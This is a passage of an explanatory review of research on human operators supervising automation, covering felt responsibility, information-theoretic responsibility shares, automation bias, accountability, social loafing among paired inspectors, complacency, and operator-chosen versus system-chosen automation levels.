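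The result supports the link between control and felt responsibility, but it only compares having some decisions to make, in the assisted version, with having none, in the autonomous version. A difference in felt responsibility is unsurprising under those conditions, and some participants may have been reporting the role that the experiment assigned to them. The vehicle also decided when to ask for help, so the thesis did not test adaptable automation. To find out whether choosing increases felt responsibility, researchers could let some participants choose when to receive requests and give others the same requests without the choice.

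Watching a video is also very different from supervising a vehicle. The participants had no real vehicle to lose, and the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's sensors half the time, which gave them plenty to think about. A real operator might wait hours for something to go wrong, and her sense of responsibility might fade in the meantime.

The thesis had a supervisor and an examiner, which is a lighter check than peer review and replication. Andersson and Othman had 20 weeks for the project, which they did at the request of EIRA Systems, a company developing a vehicle of this kind. The vehicle and its training simulator were still prototypes, and they had no existing control station to study.

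Andersson and Othman conclude that assisted autonomy gives operators the best conditions for situation awareness, provided the display makes clear how old the drone's information is. The responsibility ratings alone cannot support this conclusion. Participants were more likely to intervene when the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's, but they might have reacted to the conflict in the same way however responsible they felt.

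### How large is the operator's real share?

An operator may feel responsible because she really does influence the outcome, or she may be mistaken about her influence. To compare the two, researchers need a measure of what she contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, derived one from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Their measure estimates the person's average share in determining what happens:

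share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, such as which of two routes a vehicle takes, and Y is the machine's output, such as the route it recommends. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, which is its uncertainty to someone who has not seen the recommendation. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after they see it. The model assumes the system adds no random noise of its own, so this remaining uncertainty must come from the person. In the general version, Y includes everything the machine senses, analyses and selects.

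Entropy is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when there are two equally likely outcomes.

Suppose the machine recommends each of two routes half the time. The operator rejects its advice in 5 percent of cases, equally often for either route. Both routes are still equally likely overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is:

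H(Z|Y) = −(0.05 × log₂ 0.05) − (0.95 × log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. It rises to about 0.72 if she rejects the advice 20 percent of the time, and it is 0 if she never rejects it, even if every trip requires her approval.

However, rejecting advice at random raises the share just as much as rejecting it for good reasons. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 1, because the recommendation doesn't help predict the outcome. If she always does the opposite of the recommendation, her share is 0, because the recommendation predicts her choice perfectly. The model measures only how independent her choices are from the machine's output, so a high share doesn't mean that she chose well.

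An operator's share can also be low when she does an excellent job. Suppose the machine is wrong once in every hundred trips, and the operator checks every recommendation and corrects every error. With the same even split between routes, her share is about 0.08. A colleague who rejects one recommendation in a hundred at random gets the same share. Correcting those rare errors may be the whole reason for employing an operator, but the model doesn't include the value of each correction. So a low share does not mean that the operator is inattentive or that she could safely leave.

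When Douer and Meyer apply the model to weapons, they avoid the problem of random choices by assuming a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is and combines that knowledge with her own information in the best possible way. She then departs from the machine's advice only because of something she has seen or a difference in what she values. Real operators get tired and misjudge their abilities, so their scores need more careful interpretation.

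Later work also considers the quality of decisions. For a single past event, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) separately measures what the person uniquely contributed to the information behind the decision and how reasonable their action was. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) adjusts blame to account for the expected cost of decisions under different actions. Under either approach, an operator who chose at random would have difficulty claiming credit for independent judgement.

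Douer and Meyer apply their model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator can always attack an object the machine has passed over or stop an attack it recommends. In the settings they tried, her share of the responsibility fell below 20 percent when the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of how well it tells targets from non-targets, was more than twice hers. When it was more than three times hers, her share was close to zero. A rational operator would then nearly always follow the machine, because her own information could add very little.

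Even when her eyesight or sensors contribute little, her share can be substantial if she and the machine's designers disagree about which mistakes matter most. For example, she might be much more worried about attacking civilians than the designers were when they set the machine's threshold. In one set of calculations with a very accurate machine, a large disagreement of this kind raised her share from less than 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

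In the model, the operator has the same share of responsibility under management by consent and management by exception. In both cases, she decides whether the attack goes ahead, with the same information. The shares are equal only because the model leaves out time, and with it the risk that she will be too slow to stop an attack.

### Do people know how much they contribute?

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and how they rated their own contribution. In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. They saw rectangles of different lengths and decided whether each represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so the students couldn't be sure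 from looking.

A coloured light also showed the judgement of an automated classifier. Every student worked with two classifiers, one that was right about 69 percent of the time and one that was right about 87 percent. The researchers made the lengths harder to distinguish for half of the students. Working alone, those students could at best match the less accurate classifier, while the others could match the more accurate one. Each student made 100 decisions with each classifier, half of them for practice, and learned after every decision whether it was correct.

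Afterwards, the students answered three questions about how much they had used the classifier, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and how well they could have done without it. The table combines their answers into a rating from 1 to 7, where a higher number means they saw their own contribution as larger.

| Student's ability | Classifier | Share predicted for a rational person | Actual share | Own rating |
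|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Lower | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Higher | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Higher | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students correctly felt that they contributed less with the better classifier. Across the groups in this experiment and a second one, their average ratings correlated strongly with their average actual shares (0.94). However, this correlation comes from only six averages and is weak evidence of how well any individual judged their own contribution.

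The largest gap between prediction and behaviour occurred when students with lower ability used the more accurate classifier. A rational person's share of the result would have been 12 percent, but theirs was 46 percent. They performed worse than they would have by following the classifier's light alone, which Douer and Meyer attribute to students overestimating their own ability. The problem of random disobedience can therefore occur in practice, since people can increase their share of a result by making it worse.

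The second experiment found almost the same gap. Thirty students all did the harder task. With the accurate classifier, they took a 43 percent share, while the model again predicted 12 percent. They also used a classifier that was equally good at telling defective items from intact ones but much more biased toward flagging items, to avoid missing defects. It flagged nearly every defective item and 65 percent of the intact ones. According to the model, students should have relied on it much less and taken a 73 percent share. They took 85 percent, and their average rating of their own contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2.

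Real operators may judge their contribution less well than these students. The students did one simple task, mostly came from an engineering faculty, and got immediate feedback. A drone operator may never learn whether the car she ignored had a mine in it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a related demonstration of the model, describes the work as a proof of concept and calls for studies of more complex automation.

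The three questions also covered contribution and reliance, which are closer to causal share than to felt responsibility. Participants answered a separate question about whether "a human remains responsible for the classification process" when aided by the system. In the first experiment, students with lower ability gave this an average of 4.3 out of 7 for the more accurate classifier, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. Different questions can produce different numbers, and Douer and Meyer found that the two sets of answers followed a similar pattern once they put them on a common scale. Still, some students may have thought a person remained responsible even if the machine had done most of the work.

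Operators who still feel responsible when they have little influence might be motivated to keep checking, or they might blame themselves for results they barely affected. Douer and Meyer warn that operators who feel they have no significant impact may lose motivation or interfere more than they should. They did not test whether the feeling has these effects, but the students who overruled a better classifier show how much interference can hurt performance.

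The students' ratings of their contribution depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on their actual share. This finding comes from a statistical analysis of a single questionnaire, so it does not prove that opinions of the classifier came first. If it is right, control's effects on acceptance and on felt responsibility may work against each other. In the forecasting experiments, people who could adjust a model became more confident in it relative to themselves. An operator with the same experience might accept automation more readily but then credit it with most of the result.

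## Does feeling responsible make operators monitor more closely?

In some experiments, people who expect to answer for the accuracy of their work catch more of a machine's mistakes. The best evidence comes from students in a simulated flight task, but professional pilots showed no significant change when researchers told them they were accountable. Sharing the job with a partner sometimes weakens checking. In one inspection experiment, people who felt responsible and searched carefully still missed faults that others found.

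Researchers can't make operators feel responsible just by telling them to, so they mostly change the situation instead. They can tell an operator that she will have to justify her performance, which may make her feel more responsible, or give her a partner, which may make her feel less responsible. Both methods also change other things, such as how nervous she is or how useful another check would be.

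### What people miss when they have an aid

An experiment in Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, shows how much room there is for improvement. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

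Some of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong advice on another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter followed it every time. Researchers call missing an event an error of omission and following wrong advice an error of commission.

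The students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. They also said they tried as hard as the students without an aid. So neither doubts about the aid nor a sense of working hard kept them watching the gauges. The aid did improve their results overall, from about 84 correct responses to about 89, so relying on it most of the time was not foolish.

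### Accountable for what?

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in an experiment published in 2000. Students did a similar flight task with an imperfect aid. The researchers held some accountable for their overall performance, others for decision accuracy, response time or joystick tracking, and one group for nothing in particular. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less bias, but accountability for response time or tracking did not have this effect.

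This makes sense if people focus on whatever they expect to have to explain. A student who has to justify her tracking has reason to watch the target, which leaves her less time for the gauges. In the convoy mission, an operator whose commander asks only how quickly the vehicles got through might watch the clock more closely and the recognition software less. Telling operators that they are responsible could therefore make their monitoring worse if they think they are responsible for something other than monitoring.

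Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission partly to ignoring other information and partly to believing that the aid had better judgement. Accountability gives people a reason to check the gauges more often, which should help with lapses. It will do less for someone who sees that a gauge contradicts the aid and decides that the aid is right.

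The same research group had reported a similar benefit four years earlier. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested participants from two populations in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias.

Accountability could improve people's checking without making them feel responsible. A student may check the gauges only because she doesn't want to look careless in front of a researcher. At work, fear of embarrassment should last only while the operator expects somebody to ask about the checks, whereas a feeling of responsibility should persist even on a night shift with no managers in the building.

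These results also come from a small body of research. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins describes research on accountability in technological settings as surprisingly scarce and notes that most work on accountability has studied how people deal with other people. Some of that work, notably by psychologist Philip Tetlock, found that accountability reduced certain biases and led to more complex thinking, but Wilkins says it is unclear whether those findings apply to people who work with automation.

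### Pilots who already felt accountable

Professional pilots have their own reasons to care about a simulated aircraft, while students in a laboratory have little reason to care unless a researcher gives them one. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment in which pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays flew simulated scenarios where they could make errors of both omission and commission.

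The researchers made some of the pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who reported an internalised sense of accountability, both for their performance and for how they used the automation, were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues. They also made fewer errors.

This is the most direct evidence that felt responsibility improves monitoring, because an internalised sense of accountability is close to feeling responsible for the outcome. But it is weaker evidence than the student experiment, because the researchers did not assign pilots to feel accountable and made the comparison only after the planned one had shown no effect. Researchers can make many such unplanned comparisons, and some will look significant by chance.

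Even if the association is real, it could have several causes. Conscientiousness or a bad experience with automation could lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Pilots who checked carefully may also describe themselves as accountable because they remember checking. To test whether the feeling itself matters, researchers would have to change it and see whether checking changed too. The attempt to do this by imposing accountability did not work.

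That attempt may have failed because it added very little. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and know that somebody is likely to examine what they do in a simulator, so another reminder from a researcher might have little effect. If so, making people accountable may help those who feel little accountability to begin with, such as students, but not professionals who already feel a lot. But the pilots varied in how accountable they felt, even though they were all professionals.

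Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to remember cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. This is a problem for anyone who relies on operators' later justifications. A pilot may honestly report that she confirmed a warning against other instruments when she didn't. A supervisor would need a recording of the displays, or of where she looked, to know whether she checked.

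### Two people watching the same machine

If sole responsibility makes people more attentive, sharing it should make them less attentive. Social psychologists use the term social loafing for putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others join in. They are more likely to loaf when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is doing well, and when they are only duplicating their partner's work. A second person who monitors reliable automation is often in all of these situations.

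Organisations nevertheless use second checkers because the theoretical gain is large. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of an inspector who catches 70 percent of faults. Two such inspectors who worked independently would catch 91 percent, because the team would miss a fault only if both people missed it:

1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91

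The gain disappears if working together makes both people careless. If each caught only 45 percent, the pair would catch about 70 percent, the same as one careful person alone.

People also cross-checked an automated system's decisions less when they worked in pairs in two simulated chemical plant studies, one by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and one by Cymek in 2018, according to Cymek's later summary. In the 2018 study, the reduction was so large that the two people in a pair together did not cross-check significantly more decisions than one person alone. In two aviation studies from the same summary, two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. Those studies did not measure effort, so loafing is only one possible reason.

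People may check less in a pair because they feel less responsible, or because they expect their partner to catch most of the faults, which would make another check less useful. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a study that offers some support for the first explanation. Alnuaimi and colleagues had 140 people in 32 teams brainstorm with group software. Diffusion of responsibility, blaming others and seeing others as less human all helped explain the link between loafing and the size and dispersion of the team. However, brainstorming doesn't involve monitoring a machine or watching for alarms.

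Experiments in which two people inspect the same item one after the other better support the second explanation. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing other tasks. When the second inspector could not see the first one's ratings, neither loafed, although both knew they shared the job, so sharing the duty was not enough to reduce effort. When the second inspector could see a highly reliable first inspector's ratings, the second checked much less.

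The second inspectors in that experiment did not put the effort they saved into the parallel task that was theirs alone. This counts against the explanation that they checked less to focus on something more useful.

Cymek's own 2024 experiments used a simpler task. Participants searched noisy images for a letter E, which stood in for a tumour in a mammogram. In the second experiment, 57 participants each worked either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. The second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner, but a script produced them. The marks identified every target in the first three blocks of images and none in the last.

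| | Average time per image | Targets found in the last block, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 seconds | 3.2 |
| First inspector | 8.9 seconds | 4.0 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 seconds | 3.1 |
| Both inspectors together | 16.0 seconds | 6.1 |

The second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also found about as many targets as people working alone, so this experiment offers no clear evidence of loafing. However, the groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The second inspectors also uncovered slightly more of each image in the last block, perhaps because they noticed that their partner had started to miss targets, so the script may have hidden some loafing.

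The first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their marks, spent more than a second longer per image than people who worked alone. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is a hint that accountability to a colleague may increase attention more than sole responsibility does.

Teams found nearly twice as many targets as people working alone, whether or not individuals tried less hard. An organisation that wants fewer missed faults may therefore benefit from employing two inspectors, even if each feels less responsible. In the 2018 chemical plant study, however, the second monitor added very little checking. Cymek thinks a heavy workload could encourage loafing, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

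### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

The reliable partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. The robot only appeared to take pictures, and the researchers supplied the marks.

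The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took. In the first three blocks, the robot's marks were perfect. In the fourth, it left five of the 24 defects unmarked. The researchers had told the second group to look for anything the robot missed.

Both groups uncovered an average of 87.5 to 92 percent of each board. Their search times fell from about 19 seconds per image to about 11, and neither search time nor area uncovered differed significantly between the groups. The statistical tests of effort covered only the first three blocks, but average search times were at the same level in the fourth.

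People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot missed. People who worked after the robot found only 3.3, even though both groups looked in the same places for about as long.

Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I felt responsible for the task." Both groups agreed, with no significant difference between them. They also agreed that they had put in a lot of effort and done a very good job. Feeling responsible therefore did not protect participants against missing defects, as far as one question can measure that feeling. Some participants in the robot group may have felt fully responsible for double-checking while thinking of the robot as responsible for finding the defects. The groups might have answered differently if asked who had to make sure that no faulty board got through.

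The difference in detection is uncertain. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, which is consistent with a one-sided test, one that counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants had also signed up for separately advertised studies, either on working with robots or on visual inspection. Those who chose the robot study might have been more inclined to trust robots, or worse at finding scratches.

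Still, other research has also found that people can look at information without noticing what it shows. Cymek and colleagues cite an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in which people opened the information they needed to detect an aid's error, failed to detect it, and did not know afterwards what the information had been. In a study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, most pilots scanned the display showing the automation's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. Similarly, Bainbridge's operators could copy down readings without noticing what they were.

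An employer who only tracked where inspectors looked or asked them how hard they had tried would have rated both groups of students as equally careful. The pattern was reversed in an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, in which people filled gift bags with coloured cotton balls. Participants tended to report less effort when they worked with a robot, but filled as many bags as they did alone. Reported effort, eye movements and hand movements are not safe substitutes for testing whether people catch faults.

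### Why reliable automation makes checking harder

The circuit-board inspectors had seen the robot get 240 boards right before it missed anything. Such reliability gives people a reason to relax even if they feel as responsible as ever.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor automation while doing other tasks. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any engine fault that the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four in five when it varied. When monitoring the engine was the only task, people caught nearly all of the failures whether or not the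 reliability varied.

Every participant in this experiment had a duty to monitor the machine. Those who missed most of the failures had the same instructions as those who caught them, and they also had manual tasks to do. They seem to have learned that they could safely look elsewhere because the machine had behaved the same way for long enough.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are as susceptible to complacency as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias either. A reminder of responsibility is another kind of instruction, so it is less surprising that it had so little effect on the pilots.

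Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call operators complacent for missing failures. An operator with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show that an operator checked too little, researchers must compare how often she checked with how often an ideal monitor would have, given how often the machine fails and how serious a failure would be. An ideal monitor would rarely check a machine that almost never fails.

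The objection is good, and it applies to the 1993 experiment, which measured how many failures people caught but did not compare their checking with an ideal rate. It fits the circuit-board result less well. An inspector who sensibly decided that the robot's boards needed little checking would have spent less time on them. These students spent as much time as the people working alone but caught fewer defects.

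### When is a check worth the trouble?

A simple calculation shows how reliability and felt responsibility could interact. It is an invented illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from any of the studies above. Suppose an operator checks the machine whenever

p × L × s > C

Here p is the chance that the machine has failed, L is the loss if nobody catches the failure, s is the share of that loss the operator feels responsible for preventing, and C is the time and effort a check takes. In this example, L is 100 and C is 0.6, in the same units.

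| Chance of failure | Felt share | p × L × s | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Full | 1.0 | Yes |
| 1% | Half | 0.5 | No |
| 0.4% | Full | 0.4 | No |

With a 1 percent failure rate, an operator checks if she feels fully responsible but not if she feels half responsible. If two operators share the job equally and both reason this way, neither checks, even though a check would prevent an expected loss of 1.0 and the burden of checking is only 0.6. Each could defend her own decision, but together their decisions amount to a harmful form of social loafing.

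With a 0.4 percent failure rate, even an operator who feels fully responsible does not check. By Moray and Inagaki's standard she is not complacent, because a check isn't worth making. If the machine then fails, an investigator may well call her negligent. The calculation doesn't include that risk, which is another reason to check.

Feeling responsible changes an operator's decision to check only when the machine's failure rate is between 0.6 and 1.2 percent. In that range, an operator who feels fully responsible checks and one who feels half responsible does not. Above it both check, and below it neither does. Higher stakes lower the range. If the loss were 1,000, an operator who feels fully responsible would check at any failure rate above 0.06 percent. So responsibility might be most useful with machines that fail occasionally, or with ones that fail very rarely but catastrophically.

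People do not calculate like this. Skitka's students believed that their aid missed almost one event in five, and glancing at a gauge takes very little effort, but they still overlooked many of the events the aid missed. The calculation also assumes that a check never misses a failure. If a check catches only two failures in three, roughly the rate for the students who worked after the robot, its value in the first row falls from 1.0 to about 0.67, which barely justifies the effort. A tired operator might then be right to think that another look would hardly help, though it would be better to let her rest.

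An operator's felt share of responsibility may also shrink as the machine improves, just as Douer and Meyer's students felt they contributed less with the better classifier. Suppose the failure rate halves from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the operator comes to feel only half responsible. Her reason to check then falls from 1.0 to 0.25. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns of a related danger in military systems, where computers could weaken users' sense of moral agency and responsibility and so erode accountability.

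Designers can encourage more checking without relying on the operator's feelings. They can make checks easier, for example by putting the evidence next to the machine's conclusion. If the effort of a check in the illustration fell from 0.6 to 0.3, a fully responsible operator would check even at a 0.4 percent failure rate. Designers can also give operators more failures to find. Airport screeners almost never see a real weapon, and people who rarely find something tend to miss it when it does appear. Cymek describes how some X-ray systems add fake threats to the images of passengers' luggage so that a careful screener will regularly find something.

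## Do operators who set the automation themselves perform and monitor better?

Operators who decide when automation runs do not consistently perform or monitor better than operators without that choice. In the experiment that isolates this choice most clearly, students who could switch automation on did one of their other tasks worse and found the work more demanding. Other experiments found small benefits. These experiments did not measure how responsible operators felt, so they cannot show whether a feeling of responsibility explains any effect of control on monitoring.

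A fair comparison is difficult because someone who can switch automation on and off will probably use it at different times, and for longer or shorter periods, than a system would choose for her. If she catches more failures, the reason may just be that she spent longer working by hand. Researchers can avoid this problem with a yoked design, in which one participant decides when the automation runs and a paired participant gets the same schedule. Both do the same amount of work by hand, so a difference in their results should come from having the choice.

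### Same schedule, no choice

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used this design with 40 undergraduates in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. The students did three tasks at once on a screen that imitated some of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on cross hairs, switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched four gauges that an automated system managed. When a pointer strayed too far, a red light normally came on and the system corrected the problem. If the light stayed off, the automation had failed, and students had ten seconds to press a key. The failure rate was 10 percent for half of the students and 35 percent for the others.

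Half of the students could press the space bar to hand the joystick task to the computer for ten seconds, as often as they thought would help. Each of their partners got the same ten-second breaks without asking for them. After each of three 15-minute sessions, the screen went blank and, as a test of situation awareness, students had to report the readings on five other displays that had surrounded the tasks. At the end, they rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

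Four students could not do the tasks adequately, which left 36 in the analysis.

| Measure | Chose when to automate | Same schedule, no choice | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick error | 33.6 | 27.2 | No |
| Fuel error | 182.8 | 127.7 | Yes |
| Gauge failures caught | 88.8% | 81.7% | No |
| Readings recalled correctly | 64.4% | 71.1% | No |
| Workload rating | 73.5 | 60.5 | Yes |

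Bailey and colleagues think that choosing was in effect a fourth task. Students with the space bar had to watch their own tracking, decide whether they needed help and then ask for it, which left less attention for the fuel. The researchers call this "an added task responsibility", meaning an extra duty, and did not measure whether students felt responsible for anything.

Yoked partners differed in more than whether they chose their breaks. A student who pressed the space bar knew that a break was coming and got it when she wanted it, while her partner's breaks came without warning, whether or not she wanted one then. Both differences should have helped the students who chose, yet they managed their fuel worse, so the burden of choosing may have been larger than the results suggest.

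The result for monitoring is less clear. Students with the choice caught more of the gauge failures, as expected, but the difference was not significant. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The machine's reliability had a clearer effect, with students catching 91 percent of the failures when failures were common and 80 percent when they were rare.

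An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests another explanation for any benefit. It used the same tasks, but brain activity controlled the automation. Electrodes on each student's scalp recorded the balance between faster and slower brain waves, which the researchers treated as a sign of engagement. A computer updated this measure every two seconds and switched the joystick task between automatic and manual to keep engagement steady. A yoked partner got the same switches regardless of her own brain activity.

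Students whose own brain activity set the schedule caught 87 percent of gauge failures, and their partners caught 77 percent. This difference was not significant either. It was slightly larger than the one in the space-bar experiment, even though nobody had consciously chosen the schedule. If both differences are real, students may have monitored better because the breaks came at good times for them, whether or not they had chosen those times.

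The space-bar experiment was also a weak test of the expectation, because students controlled the automation for the joystick task but had to catch failures in the automation for the gauges, which they did not control. Someone in charge of a machine might watch that machine more closely without paying more attention to everything else. In a stronger test, the automation that participants control would fail occasionally, and researchers would ask participants how responsible they felt for catching the failures.

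### Was choosing the problem, or the button?

Students who used the space bar more often had larger joystick errors and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues suggest that deciding when to press it distracted them. But students had been told to press the bar when their tracking was slipping, so those who tracked badly had more reason to press it. The analysis also seems to have treated 54 data points from 18 people as if each session involved a different person. That makes the relationship look more certain than it is, particularly for workload, which students rated only once.

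Most students used the automation very little, typically for about 7 percent of the time, or around 19 presses in 45 minutes. A few used it for up to 40 percent of the time. According to Bailey and colleagues, earlier research by Lee and Moray and by Riley also found that people tend to keep manual control when they could automate a task. Operators may rarely use automation even if they want the option.

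The ten-second limit probably made choosing more of a nuisance than necessary. Bailey and colleagues took it from the average length of an automatic period in the brain-wave experiment, and they acknowledge that longer periods, or periods that operators set themselves, might have worked better. The experiment shows that control can be a burden when operators have to renew it constantly. The same may not be true for someone who sets a level of automation once and leaves it for an hour.

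### When the system makes the choice

Designers usually have to choose between automation that the operator adjusts and automation that adjusts itself. Bailey and colleagues compared the students who switched the automation with the space bar to those whose brain activity switched it. Only workload differed significantly, with average ratings of 73.5 for the space bar and 58.6 for the brain-wave system. However, the two groups came from separate experiments, so the researchers had not randomly assigned students to the two systems.

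The brain-wave system may have been most useful for people who tend to leave things to a machine. In that experiment, students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency recalled 55 percent of the readings, compared with 73 percent for the others. Students with this tendency who had the yoked schedule did worst of all. When their own brain activity controlled the switching, students with this tendency did about as well as everyone else. This comparison rests on groups of about nine people, and remembering readings is only a small part of situation awareness.

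Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) used a more demanding task and gave people much more training. Their 36 participants trained for three hours on a simulated, highly automated process plant, then operated it for four hours, both in quiet and under noise. Some set the level of automation themselves. For others, the system changed it after particular events or when their performance fell.

None of these arrangements led to clearly better performance. But participants who set the level of automation themselves managed the plant more actively and were more confident, while those whose automation responded to their performance reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson (2025) reviews such research in *Teaming With Technology* and suggests that operators may experience help as a correction when it arrives as they falter.

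Choosing the automation level was less of a strain than some of the alternatives in the process plant, but more of a strain in the experiments by Bailey and colleagues. Training may explain part of the difference, since the students with the space bar had only 20 minutes of practice. The alternatives also differed, because a system that steps in after a mistake implies a judgment of the person's work, while one that adjusts to brain activity does not.

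The experiment by Sauer and colleagues comes closer to measuring attention than a performance score does, because people must follow what the plant is doing to manage it actively. But an operator can make many adjustments and still miss a failed valve. Self-confidence also differs from felt responsibility, since an operator may be sure that she can handle the plant and still think of its output as the automation's work.

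In an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012), participants supervised several uncrewed aircraft and analysed images as one of their tasks. In some trials they could change the level of automation for the image task whenever they liked, and in others the software changed it according to their performance. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report that when participants set the level themselves, they did slightly better at a separate change-detection task and took slightly longer over the images.

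This is some of the better evidence that control improves attention, because the improvement appeared in a task other than the one participants were adjusting. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that setting the level may keep operators involved and alert to unexpected events, but they do not say that participants felt more responsible. Setting the level also had a drawback, which fits the finding that managing automation is itself work.

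However, the two arrangements did not follow the same schedule in the experiment, so participants may have used different levels of automation when they were free to choose. If they did more of the image task themselves, that could explain both the slower work and the greater alertness.

The changes in level might also have kept operators alert, whoever made the changes. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this possibility with 24 people in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The level changed with performance for one group and after set periods of time for the other. The two groups performed about equally well, so any change might help, perhaps by breaking up the work. But the levels changed significantly more often in the first group, so Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked experiment as a follow-up.

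### What people choose when they can

Letting operators set the automation does not guarantee that they will stay closely involved. In the experiment by Kidwell and colleagues, highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level of automation, management by exception, while less extraverted participants tended to choose a middle level, management by consent. Two people with the same authority over their automation could therefore be in very different positions when it made a mistake.

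Operators can also choose combinations of levels that work poorly together. In other experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants first assigned new jobs to aircraft and then planned routes for them. They finished both tasks faster when the tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A later experiment suggested that mixed levels made it harder for people to keep track of what the software was doing.

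The researchers set these levels, and an operator who had chosen them herself might remember them better. But she also has more to remember when she can change more settings. In the convoy mission, she might let the helicopter choose its own route, set one ground robot to wait for her approval, and forget an hour later which machine was waiting.

### Delegating to a team of robots

Delegation lets operators control how much detail they put in an instruction as well as when they use automation. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested delegation with a simple form of Playbook in their 2005 capture-the-flag experiments, known as RoboFlag.

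Two years later, Freedy and colleagues judged that this work had "partially validated" the idea for a relatively simple task. They had little reason to understate the results, since Parasuraman was an author of both papers and the second one proposed a new delegation interface. They warned that delegation might increase or unbalance workload and that operators might lose time switching between tasks. They wanted tests in tactically realistic scenarios before anyone used such an interface in battle.

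*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee of the US National Academies, concludes that Playbook-style delegation can reduce workload. It cites RoboFlag as evidence that the approach works in unpredictable conditions, and a 2011 study by Miller and colleagues as evidence that it works in situations the plays were not designed for. But the committee lists the effects on situation awareness as a research gap. It warns that an operator who queues up many tasks for the automation may become less aware of the situation and less likely to notice that she needs to intervene.

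Ruff and Calhoun give an example of how delegation frees attention. In one design, operators used a stick and throttle to draw an aircraft's future path on a map as a flexible line. They could usually draw a complex path in less than a minute. Based on an estimate of how long flying the same path by hand would take, drawing it would save about 90 percent of the operator's attention.

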